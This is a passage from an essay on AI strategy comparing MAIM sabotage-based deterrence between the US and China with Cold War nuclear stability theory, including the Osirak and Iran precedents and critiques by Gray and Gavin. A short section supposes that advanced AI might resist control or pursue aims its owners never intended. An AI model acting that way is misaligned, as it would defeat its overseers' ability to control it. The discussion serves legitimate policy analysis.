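The last measure reverses the advice of the nuclear strategists. Kent wanted both superpowers to protect their missiles, but under MAIM stability depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) that a government that wants MAIM to work should not give its AI companies the highest level of security. This is in tension with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a company that a foreign intelligence service can get into may also be easier for others to steal from.

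### Prevention in place of punishment

Nuclear deterrence and MAIM both rely on a threat, but they work differently at each step.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or cripples the project |
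| What has to survive | Weapons for retaliation | The means of sabotage |
| What a government risks by waiting | Little, if its weapons are safe | Losing the chance to act |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious redline, good visibility of the threat, reliable knowledge of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it meets the other three: an ability to retaliate that survives an attack, retaliation that works, and weapons that stay under control.

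Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these tests do not apply. They argue that MAIM does not need retaliation, because a state sabotages a project in response to a threat rather than an attack. It does not need attribution either, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a government that will never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and want it to last only some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

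This is a fair reply to the list, but anyone who makes it concedes that MAIM is prevention. The reply also leaves open whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that a government loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it wrecked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

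Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and would spend 5 on trying. If sabotage would only destroy the project, it must be more than 95 per cent likely to work to deter the government from trying. If sabotage would also do damage the government values at 50 to the rest of the country, a chance of about 63 per cent would be enough. A threat to the project alone therefore deters only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. Adding punishment strengthens the threat, but it also gives the victim more reason to retaliate.

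Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose a less alarming method than recursion. If it refused all talks and carried on, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

The threat of sabotage can also change what governments do when they are unsure about each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the game that people who favour racing usually have in mind. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

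Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because racing brings risks such as preventive war, and suggest that carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative. If the threat of sabotage reduced the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, a government that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. But a government that expected its rival to race would still race, because racing would score 2 and holding back 0. The threat would therefore make restraint possible but not guarantee it, and each side would still need some way to know what the other was doing.

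RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a less hopeful result. It models sabotage as a choice open to both the United States and China. If they play only once, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage, which is not what Hendrycks and his colleagues mean by deterrence. Players who expect to meet again can sometimes keep cooperating, because cheating can be punished later. But the prospect of punishment deters much less when a project might end the rivalry for good.

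### What would serve as a second strike?

The ability to sabotage a rival's AI project may not last in the way that survivable nuclear weapons do. Sabotage depends on getting into the rival's networks or reaching its data centres, and the rival may be building AI that could stop both. Rehman and his colleagues concluded that a state could prevent an attack altogether if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it.

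A state whose sabotage had failed could also threaten to use nuclear weapons. But if its nuclear forces would survive against a superintelligent rival, as Fearon expects, the rival's lead does not threaten the state's survival, and the main reason for sabotage disappears. If they would not survive, the state has nothing to fall back on once the rival's project succeeds. The best case for MAIM is that governments would not know whether their forces would survive and would be frightened enough to act.

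Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He would rather the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI projects and made their own projects and societies hard to disable. Each would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences, and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

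In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Mazarr's colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also take inspiration from measures that steadied the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it reaches AGI first.

This is much closer to what Wohlstetter and Kent recommended, but it depends on superintelligence arriving slowly. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than others, so that no single moment gives either side an overwhelming advantage. If recursive self-improvement produced such an advantage within months, a protected data centre might not help the side that was behind very much. Protection is also expensive, as Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The owner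 pays for it in advance, and an attacker can still choose whichever weak point is left.

### When the ability to sabotage is shrinking

A government that expects its means of sabotage to get weaker has a reason to use them early. This reason for preventive action can apply even if the government would prefer to wait for better information.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival's project gave that rival dominance, and 20 through retaliation if it attacked the project. An attack today has an 80 per cent chance of working. In a year, the government will know whether the project is a bid for dominance. Let *q* be the probability that it is.

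Attacking today brings an average loss of 20 + 20*q*, because there is a one-in-five chance that the attack fails to stop a dangerous project. If an attack will still have an 80 per cent chance of working next year, the average loss from waiting is 40*q*, which is never more than the loss from attacking today, so the government can wait to find out whether the project is dangerous. But if the chance will have fallen to 40 per cent, the average loss from waiting is 80*q*. Attacking today is then better whenever *q* is above one third, so the government would attack even some projects that were probably harmless.

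Anything that makes a project harder to sabotage later, such as underground data centres, better security or faster progress, can therefore prompt an earlier attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They blame this danger on the race and not on MAIM, and it is why they want states to limit how well they protect their projects. But a government that believed the threat of sabotage would have a strong reason to protect its projects as fast as it could.

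The leading state may also want to attack early. Mueller notes that a state could attack the forces its rival would use for sabotage, or try to preserve its lead by attacking the rival's own AI. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold described how the two sides' fears could reinforce each other. If each side thinks the other will attack once it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Schelling's burglar example has the same problem, but here each side also fears that the other will soon be much better armed.

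### How much can rivals see?

A state has to know roughly how far a rival has got before it can decide whether to sabotage the rival's AI project. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that judging a rival's progress will be much harder than the proposal assumes. Spies can count chips and find data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, which leave few outward signs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, R1, that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

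Arnold adds that progress might come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow and that the work is spread across many companies and sites. Governments may also spread false information about their progress. Spying can raise tensions too, because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal what is needed to build it.

A government might overlook a real bid for dominance, or it might mistake a company's purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service as the start of one. As with missile warnings, false alarms can outnumber real ones when the real event is rare. If one large project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies correctly classify nine out of ten bids and nine out of ten ordinary projects, only about a third of the projects they flag will be real bids.

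Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway, and that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections. They are right about the spying, but under MAIM governments would have to act on what their spies report, so an error that would otherwise not have been acted on could start a conflict. Mazarr's summary of the RAND commentary includes the objection that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

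In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners when they rush. MAIM would benefit from more openness but not from a faster race, since rivals need time to notice a project and agree on a response.

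### The gap between the United States and China

The visible gap between American and Chinese models is small. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was about six months behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, which are American, on 3 December 2026. The gap may be larger in skills that matter for sabotage. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

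Wildeford and Delaney see a small gap as a reason to doubt that anyone will achieve dominance. China could also keep up by stealing American models, although Delaney notes that it might lack the computing power to make full use of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on possibly doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. At a decade per year, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. At a decade per month, it would equal thirty years. These figures assume that the follower does not speed up until it reaches the same point, and that weapons development is limited by research. Mazarr expects that many discoveries would still take years to test and manufacture.

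Raschka's estimate also covers only released models. A bid for dominance would probably begin with unreleased ones, so a rival would need to know the gap between those, which it could learn only by spying.

### Where is the redline?

A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

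Hendrycks and Khoja say they have named a redline, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise redlines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the risk restrains them.

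Ambiguity can deter, but in both examples the line lies close to a definite act that everyone would recognise, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. Companies already use AI to assist their research. If AI's share of that work rose from half to nine tenths and then to all of it, a rival might not be able to identify a day when the line was crossed. A rival that attacked at nine tenths would think it was enforcing the line, while its victim would consider the attack unprovoked.

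The line may also come too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, writes that deterrence of this kind requires a stage of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before superintelligence arrives. He argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if a recursion turned out to be faster. But an earlier line would prohibit more ordinary research, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

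### Could a project survive sabotage?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre or move a model's training elsewhere. It might also split the training among many sites or put the work in protected underground facilities. Rehman and his colleagues thought neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

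Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leading projects still need enormous data centres, and that protecting these would take a lot of time and effort and make the developer less competitive. Delaney adds that China might tamper with American models, or merely claim to have, and leave the United States unsure whether it could trust the models with military work.

How much sabotage is needed depends on the aim. Stopping American AI research altogether might well be impossible without a major war. But if the leader is only three months ahead, an attack that delayed it by six months would put the attacker three months in front. The former leader would then have the same reason to attack. Delaney therefore expects China would have to accept limits on its own AI if it wanted the United States to slow down without retaliating.

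### Would retaliation get out of hand?

Firing missiles at a data centre to stop a rival from training an AI model would be an act of war in response to a legal and normal activity. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a cyberattack could be extremely dangerous, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging one. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

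Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate everyone else is itself an aggressive act, so sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change once governments understand what is at stake, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. An escalation ladder would let a state begin with mild measures and show that it was serious before anyone fired a missile.

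The ladder is a sensible idea, but Hendrycks and Khoja's example counts against it. They cite the American nuclear threat as proof that vague warnings can prevent cyberattacks on infrastructure. If that threat works, it should also discourage cyberattacks on large data centres, the kind of sabotage MAIM would rely on most.

The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research in a state close to paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think an unstructured race would be worse. Both could be true, since MAIM might be safer than a race in which governments had made no plans and never spoken, yet more dangerous than one in which they had agreed not to attack.

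### How likely is it to work?

Delaney has tried to quantify the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

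Delaney describes 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but his second step already includes that delay. On his figures, the chance that sabotage causes a six-month delay is 42 per cent, and the chance that it does so and the United States also gives way is 25 per cent. The result is also sensitive to small changes. Lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. All of these cases involve actual sabotage, so the estimate is little help in judging whether the threat alone would be enough.

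### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran suggests a way to test MAIM, because states have attacked nuclear programmes several times. The table gives the three best-known cases.

| | What the attack destroyed | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | An unfinished French-built reactor, Osirak, which Israeli aircraft bombed | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but scholars dispute whether the attack delayed a bomb | A larger, secret weapons programme |
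| Iran, about 2009–10 | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium, which the Stuxnet computer worm damaged | Estimates run from very little to about two years | Iran replaced the machines and had nearly 20,000 by 2013 |
| Iran, June 2025 | Much of the enrichment programme, in Israeli and American air strikes | From a few months in an early US intelligence report to as much as two years in a later Pentagon estimate | Iranian missile attacks, less access for inspectors, and a wider war from February 2026 |

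States do sometimes sabotage programmes that frighten them, as MAIM predicts, using cyberattacks and assassination as well as bombs. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria neither rebuilt it nor retaliated.

But the threat of attack did not stop any of these programmes from starting, and in Iraq the attack seems to have made the government more determined. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the bombing and started one in secret afterwards. Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, estimated that the Iraqi effort grew from 400 scientists to 7,000. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

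Similarly, outsiders knew less about Iran's programme after the strikes of June 2025. Before the strikes, international inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran then suspended cooperation with them, and they could no longer confirm where the material was. An attack can thus make a programme harder to monitor, which is a serious problem for a deterrence scheme that may require more than one attack.

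A short delay could matter more in AI than it did in these cases, so the nuclear record may understate what sabotage could achieve. Iran was trying to build something that other countries had possessed for decades, so a two-year delay made little difference to the balance of power. If AI rivals are only months apart, a delay of that length might decide who leads, or give them time to negotiate.

But none of the countries in these cases had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China's nuclear programme is a better precedent for a contest between great powers. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking it, and President Kennedy had a diplomat find out whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. The Soviet leaders were not interested, President Johnson decided against acting alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how the United States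 would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but again no attack followed.

Both superpowers therefore held back from sabotaging China's nuclear programme, even though it worried them and China had no nuclear weapons in 1964. Under MAIM, states would have to attack a rival that has hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a few Chinese bombs never threatened to end American power, while superintelligence might. That may be so, but leaders would have to be sure enough of it to risk nuclear war before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

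## The view that the nuclear lessons are unsound or do not carry over

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about which Cold War lessons apply to AI, but both assume that strategists had learned something reliable about nuclear rivals. Some historians and strategists doubt that assumption. Others accept the lessons for missiles but think AI is too different from missiles for the lessons to carry over.

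### Gray's attack on stability theory

In his 1980 *Daedalus* article *Strategic Stability Reconsidered*, Colin Gray, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, challenged the belief that two superpowers are safest when neither can protect its cities and both can protect their weapons. He made the case at much greater length the next year in *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (Gray, 1981), a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency.

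Gray thought American analysts had arrived at this belief by first concluding that nobody would be able to defend cities against missiles, and then deciding that this was desirable because it removed the reason to strike first. They also expected Soviet leaders to come to share the belief. In 1970 one American specialist, Roman Kolkowicz, wrote that Soviet doctrine seemed to be about five years behind.

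By 1981 Soviet thinking had still not converged with American thinking. The Soviet Union had strengthened its silos and command bunkers, prepared civil defences, and continued planning to fight a nuclear war and survive it as a state. Soviet planners did not classify weapons as stabilising or destabilising. Gray also thought the theory had failed a test. In the late 1960s American opponents of missile defence had argued that it would drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 then restricted such defences, but the Soviet Union built the missiles anyway.

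The theory also left out the purpose of American nuclear forces, which was to back the United States' promise to defend Western Europe, where Soviet armies were stronger. If the nuclear balance were perfectly stable, a president losing a war in Europe could not credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons. NATO's strategy therefore needed a little instability in America's favour. Kent had noticed the same tension and accepted it. Gray wanted to resolve it by giving the United States a reasonable prospect of both defeating the Soviet state and surviving the war, and he called that condition stable.

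He worried most that each side would assume the other thought as it did. An American president might believe that Soviet leaders were deterred because any attack could soon lead to catastrophe. Soviet leaders might believe that they could win, and that the president must know it and would back down.

In August 1980, the Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* called Soviet leaders' thinking "a matter of conjecture" because they explained so little of it. Later evidence only partly supports Gray. He was right that the Soviet Union had not adopted the American theory, but the Soviet officials who chose survivable missiles over vulnerable ones around 1970 had reached Wohlstetter's conclusion without that theory. Gray interpreted the stronger silos as preparation for fighting a war, which they may also have been.

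His remedy is harder to defend. He expected Soviet planners to see American defences for cities as nothing more than "common sense". But former Soviet officials later described a fear of an American first strike, and a programme to protect American cities while destroying Soviet missiles would have confirmed it.

### Did the United States accept being deterred?

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* makes a similar criticism of Washington. Trinkunas and Lin summarise Gavin as finding that the United States "has never truly accepted that it should be deterred" by an adversary's nuclear weapons. President Nixon, who signed the arms treaties of 1972, wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the argument for stability. After the treaties, the United States spent enormous sums on the MX, the Trident II, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Several of these were most useful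 for destroying Soviet forces.

American leaders had a reason for this besides their dislike of being vulnerable. They wanted to stop other countries, above all West Germany, from building nuclear weapons. West German leaders would forgo them only if they believed that the United States would use its own to stop a Soviet invasion, and would use them outside Germany. To make that believable, the United States had to be willing to use nuclear weapons first and able to destroy Soviet forces. Discouraging the spread of nuclear weapons thus worked against stability between the superpowers.

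The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) points out that many official American reports described the country's vulnerability to Soviet weapons as stabilising, and that administrations of both parties openly pursued strategic stability. "Never truly accepted" is therefore a fair description of American weapons purchases and planning, but not of declared policy.

Schelling had explained why governments should remove the reasons to strike first, but he also proposed exploiting the fear of a first strike. In the paper that President Kennedy read in July 1961, he advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use them to frighten Soviet leaders and not to win the battle. The country should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Nitze thought this was hopeless, because if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union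 might use six, and the United States would then use twelve, until somebody decided that a full first strike was sensible.

Gavin also doubts the history behind the theory. Schelling and his colleagues feared surprise attacks like Pearl Harbor and accidental wars like that of 1914. But American leaders had known for months that war with Japan was likely, and most historians now think governments chose war in 1914 rather than being forced into it by their mobilisation timetables. This weakens Bracken's comparison of nuclear alerts with the mobilisations of 1914, but does less damage to his argument about the alerts themselves, which rested on how the two command systems worked.

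Gavin thinks political settlements did more for peace than the design of weapons. The superpowers reached an understanding over Berlin and West Germany in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Relations broke down in the late 1970s, after the two sides had become roughly equal and signed treaties. The Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, set off the last great crisis of the Cold War even though it had features that American negotiators had recommended as stabilising.

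These cases show that survivable weapons are neither necessary nor sufficient for good relations. But Kent and Wohlstetter, who never promised good relations, wanted to make sure that nobody would gain by firing first even when relations were at their worst. The SS-20 crisis did end without anyone firing.

### The competition that was supposed to stop

Two books published in 2020, Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, use the same record to argue against the theory of the nuclear revolution. The theory holds that nuclear superiority is worthless once two rivals can each destroy the other after absorbing an attack. It implies that the rivals should have stopped competing in nuclear weapons at that point, but they did not.

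Lieber and Press think the nuclear arms competition was rational. A secure second strike can become insecure as technology improves, so a state must work to keep its own and has reason to look for ways to take away its rival's. Green argues that American leaders used arms control to compete. The treaties limited the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was doing well, and left the United States free to improve their quality, where it was ahead. He and Austin Long also found that Soviet leaders took the American advances seriously and worried about their own ability to retaliate.

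Nuclear powers are still looking for advantages. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives several recent examples. In January 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of American missile defences, and in March 2026 President Macron said France would enlarge its arsenal. Elbridge Colby, who co-edited the 2013 volume on strategic stability and is now a senior Pentagon official, wants "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us".

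### What leaders did when war was close

Robert Jervis gave the best-known defence of the nuclear revolution in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He knew that American war plans did not fit the theory, but thought the plans were mistaken. The important evidence, in his view, was how leaders behaved in crises. He argued that leaders who know their country could be destroyed whatever they do will avoid large risks, even if their generals have a plan for winning. Kenneth Waltz went further, claiming that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero" (quoted in Luba Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty*, 2026).

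Gavin himself supplies some of the support for this. In an interview, *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), he said that presidents do not seek contests of nerve. Nixon was the only one he could find who was willing to take nuclear risks for effect, and even Nixon backed off. In 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on alert as a signal during a war in the Middle East. Gavin thinks, based on Soviet records, that Moscow did not pick up the signal.

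The superpowers sought advantage in peacetime and behaved carefully in crises. Jervis can explain their care in crises better than his critics can. But his explanation also counts against Kent and Wohlstetter, because if leaders hold back whenever a few warheads might get through, it hardly matters whether Kent's index is 0.38 or 0.95. Gavin similarly argues that if nuclear weapons produce stability by themselves, governments did not need years of treaty negotiations to protect it.

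The strength of the record of caution as evidence depends on how severe the crises were. Gray thought that not even Cuba was a real test, because neither side had a strong motive for starting a general war. In his view, the real test would be "that one occasion in forty or fifty years" when leaders thought nearly everything was at stake and saw no peaceful way out. If such occasions arise at random, once in 45 years on average, there is about a two in five chance that none would occur in the 42 years, from 1949 to 1991, when the two superpowers faced each other with nuclear weapons.

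Caution may therefore be enough in most crises but fail in the worst one. The quality of the forces matters most in that crisis, which is a reason to keep Kent's advice even if Jervis is right about the past.

### Countries that mean different things by deterrence

Gray wrote about the Soviet Union, but the disagreement continued after its collapse. Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West still understand deterrence differently. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" continues through peace and war and combines military force with other kinds of pressure. It leaves more room for coercion, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation than most Western versions. China differs from both. As Gavin notes, until quite recently it seemed relaxed about facing two rivals with far larger nuclear forces, a position that would have alarmed Wohlstetter.

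Zatsepina worries that governments will build these differences into AI that advises them in a crisis. One state's system might work as its designers intended and still misread what a rival meant. She does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

The advice to protect one's weapons holds up fairly well against this criticism. A rival does not need to accept, or even know, the American theory to see that it cannot destroy a submarine it cannot find. If Gray was right that Soviet leaders feared for their state more than for their citizens, the weapons would have to threaten different targets, but they would still have to survive a first strike. Kent's advice about alerts holds up less well, because he wanted leaders to learn to see an early alert as reassuring, and that works only if the rival has learned the same thing.

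### A technology that companies build and everyone uses

People who object to comparing AI with nuclear technology usually start with the question of who builds it. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed out that states developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, while private companies do most AI research for commercial reasons. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that much recent progress in AI has come from openly released models.

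Schelling could treat Washington and Moscow as the only two players because they owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. With AI, a company may take a step that alarms a foreign government without its own government having decided anything. Military AI projects are also hard to tell from civilian ones, which is one of the difficulties with threats of sabotage, but civilian nuclear reactors raised the same problem, as Israel's attack on Osirak showed. And a government that puts a company's software into a warning system still owns the missiles and decides who may fire them, so the lessons about false alarms and command apply unchanged.

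Armies and offices also use AI every day, so governments have no clear line between use and non-use to defend, and an agreement never to be the first to use it would make no sense. Nuclear weapons do have such a line, because nobody has used one in war since 1945 and everyone would know if somebody did.

One advantage of constant use is that people learn how the technology fails. But they cannot learn from everyday use whether a disarming strike would work because, as Fearon pointed out, no state can test one under real conditions. This uncertainty restrained attackers in the Cold War and should still restrain them.

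### Nothing to count

Kent's calculations start from numbers of missiles, warheads and silos, and AI has no such unit. An analyst could count chips, but their value depends on the software, so better methods can change the balance even if nobody buys more chips. A country with 100,000 chips looks far behind a rival with 200,000 of the same type. But if its methods need only a third of the computing that its rival's need for the same result, its chips can do as much as 300,000 of its rival's.

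Nobody can therefore calculate an index of stability for two AI programmes, or say with confidence when a window of vulnerability will open between them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply ideas about parity to AI. But the nuclear numbers were less reliable than they looked. American intelligence counted Soviet silos correctly and was still wrong about the window, because it overestimated the accuracy of the missiles. Wohlstetter warned that peacetime totals are misleading, and his warning applies to chips at least as well as to bombers.

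Analysts studying AI's effect on nuclear forces can still count the missiles and submarines, so they can keep Kent's method. But AI makes it less certain how many would survive, so they have to work with a wider range of results.

### Copying and speed

A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and some developers give theirs away. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling materials. That approach will not work for AI models, though it may work for the chips that run them.

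Copying should also shorten any lead. A rival that can catch up within months has less reason to fear the lead, unless the leader can do something irreversible first. But a rival that copies a model still needs the sensors, missiles and trained people to use it with. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries took years or decades to absorb technologies such as electricity, and that the ability to absorb them often mattered more than inventing them.

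The essay also considers what would happen if South Korea acquired much better tools for tracking North Korea's nuclear weapons. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so Powell's rule about the number of nuclear powers does not cover it, but it already has plans to attack the North's with conventional ones. If it could track them better, North Korean leaders would have one more government to fear, and the argument that each additional possible attacker makes a crisis harder to keep stable becomes more relevant as AI spreads.

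Speed may undermine the older ideas more than anything else. Acton's distinction between crisis stability and arms-race stability depends on how long a government has to respond. The distinction worked in the 1970s because a new missile took about a decade to develop. If AI could produce an important new military capability within weeks, a government might face both problems at once, because the military balance could change during a crisis.

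A state might not know that the balance had changed. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the first superintelligence is unlikely to produce evidence as clear. The essay adds that the atomic bomb's effect was immediate and visible to everyone, while AI's may be neither. Ding's work is a reason to expect slower change in armies than in laboratories. If that expectation is wrong, survivable forces become more valuable, because their owner does not need to know exactly what a rival can do. But a force that takes ten years to build would then have to withstand methods that nobody has thought of yet.

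### A weapon with aims of its own

Keeping nuclear weapons safe means controlling people, through locks, chains of command and treaties. Advanced AI might itself resist control or pursue aims its owners never intended. The Modern War Institute essay treats this as a problem with no nuclear equivalent, because even a doomsday machine has no will.

In Schelling's game and in Powell's, both players would rather avoid war. An AI system with its own aims would be a third player, and nobody could assume it shared this preference. The nuclear debate offers little guidance on making such a system trustworthy, but more on what happens when a government hands over authority in advance, as with pre-delegation and Perimeter.

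### Bracken's second nuclear age

Paul Bracken, whose 1983 book described how two command systems could drive each other towards war, now thinks the danger has changed form. After the Cold War, he argued that a second nuclear age had begun, with more nuclear powers and no simple contest between two sides. According to *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* (Laird, 2025), he thought it dangerously wrong to assume that nuclear weapons would become less important.

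In September 2026 he added AI to the argument. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) predicts that the next fifteen years will be intrinsically more dangerous, "perhaps unacceptably so", whatever policy any one country follows. Bracken gives three causes: AI is connecting new technologies such as cyberweapons, drones and weapons in space; nuclear weapons have returned to competition between states, including smaller ones; and economic power and advanced technology have spread to countries that once had little of either. He thinks AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces.

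His main military example is the tracking of targets that survive by moving, including missile launchers and submarines. He compares this to the apps that American car insurers offer in return for a discount, which record speed, braking and routes. From the pattern, the company can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison explains the method well, but it is weak evidence that the method works on submarines, because their crews try to avoid detection and don't carry a device that reports their movements.

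Bracken writes that people recognise the classic dangers of the Cold War but will have to discover those of the present age as they go. The history of the first nuclear age supports this view. Wohlstetter explained the vulnerability of bombers thirteen years after Hiroshima, when the bombers were already in the open. Bracken's own book on command systems appeared after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If AI follows the same course, the most useful analysis will arrive after the first close calls. Bracken also expects technological advantages to be short-lived, because rivals copy them or find something better. That would leave less time to learn from each one.

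### Is there anything better to borrow from?

The Modern War Institute essay accepts most of these differences but still recommends the nuclear literature, arguing that no other body of thought in strategic studies quite matches it on mutual vulnerability, managing escalation and disruptive technology. Even *Contra Schelling*, a 2025 article that questions whether Schelling's assumptions hold in a world with more centres of power, finds lasting value in his work on limiting nuclear escalation.

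Some writers prefer to compare AI with other technologies. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a paper by OpenAI that likens AI to the marine chronometer, which let navies find their longitude, and to the telegraph. These comparisons are better than the nuclear one for understanding how a general-purpose technology changes the strength of nations over decades, but they offer little help in predicting what two governments might do in a crisis.

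The nuclear literature is the fullest available, but it is not necessarily right. Its evidence on crises comes from a few dozen years and mostly from two countries, and Gavin has shown how much of the literature began with a doubtful reading of 1914 and 1941. It is still the right place to start for AI that finds missiles, interprets warnings or advises a president, because the weapons at risk are nuclear and the Cold War is the main record of how governments handled them. For a race between two AI programmes, the Cold War is only an analogy, and it is less reliable because there is nothing like missiles to count, the developers are private and the technology changes quickly.

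## Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

Kent and his colleagues concluded that there was little reason to strike first in the late 1980s, mainly because thousands of warheads were on submarines that nobody could find. Mobile missiles on land also depend on concealment. If AI could locate both, Kent's method would show a much stronger reason to strike first.

### The two answers

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three ways to protect an arsenal: harden it, hide it, or have plenty of weapons.

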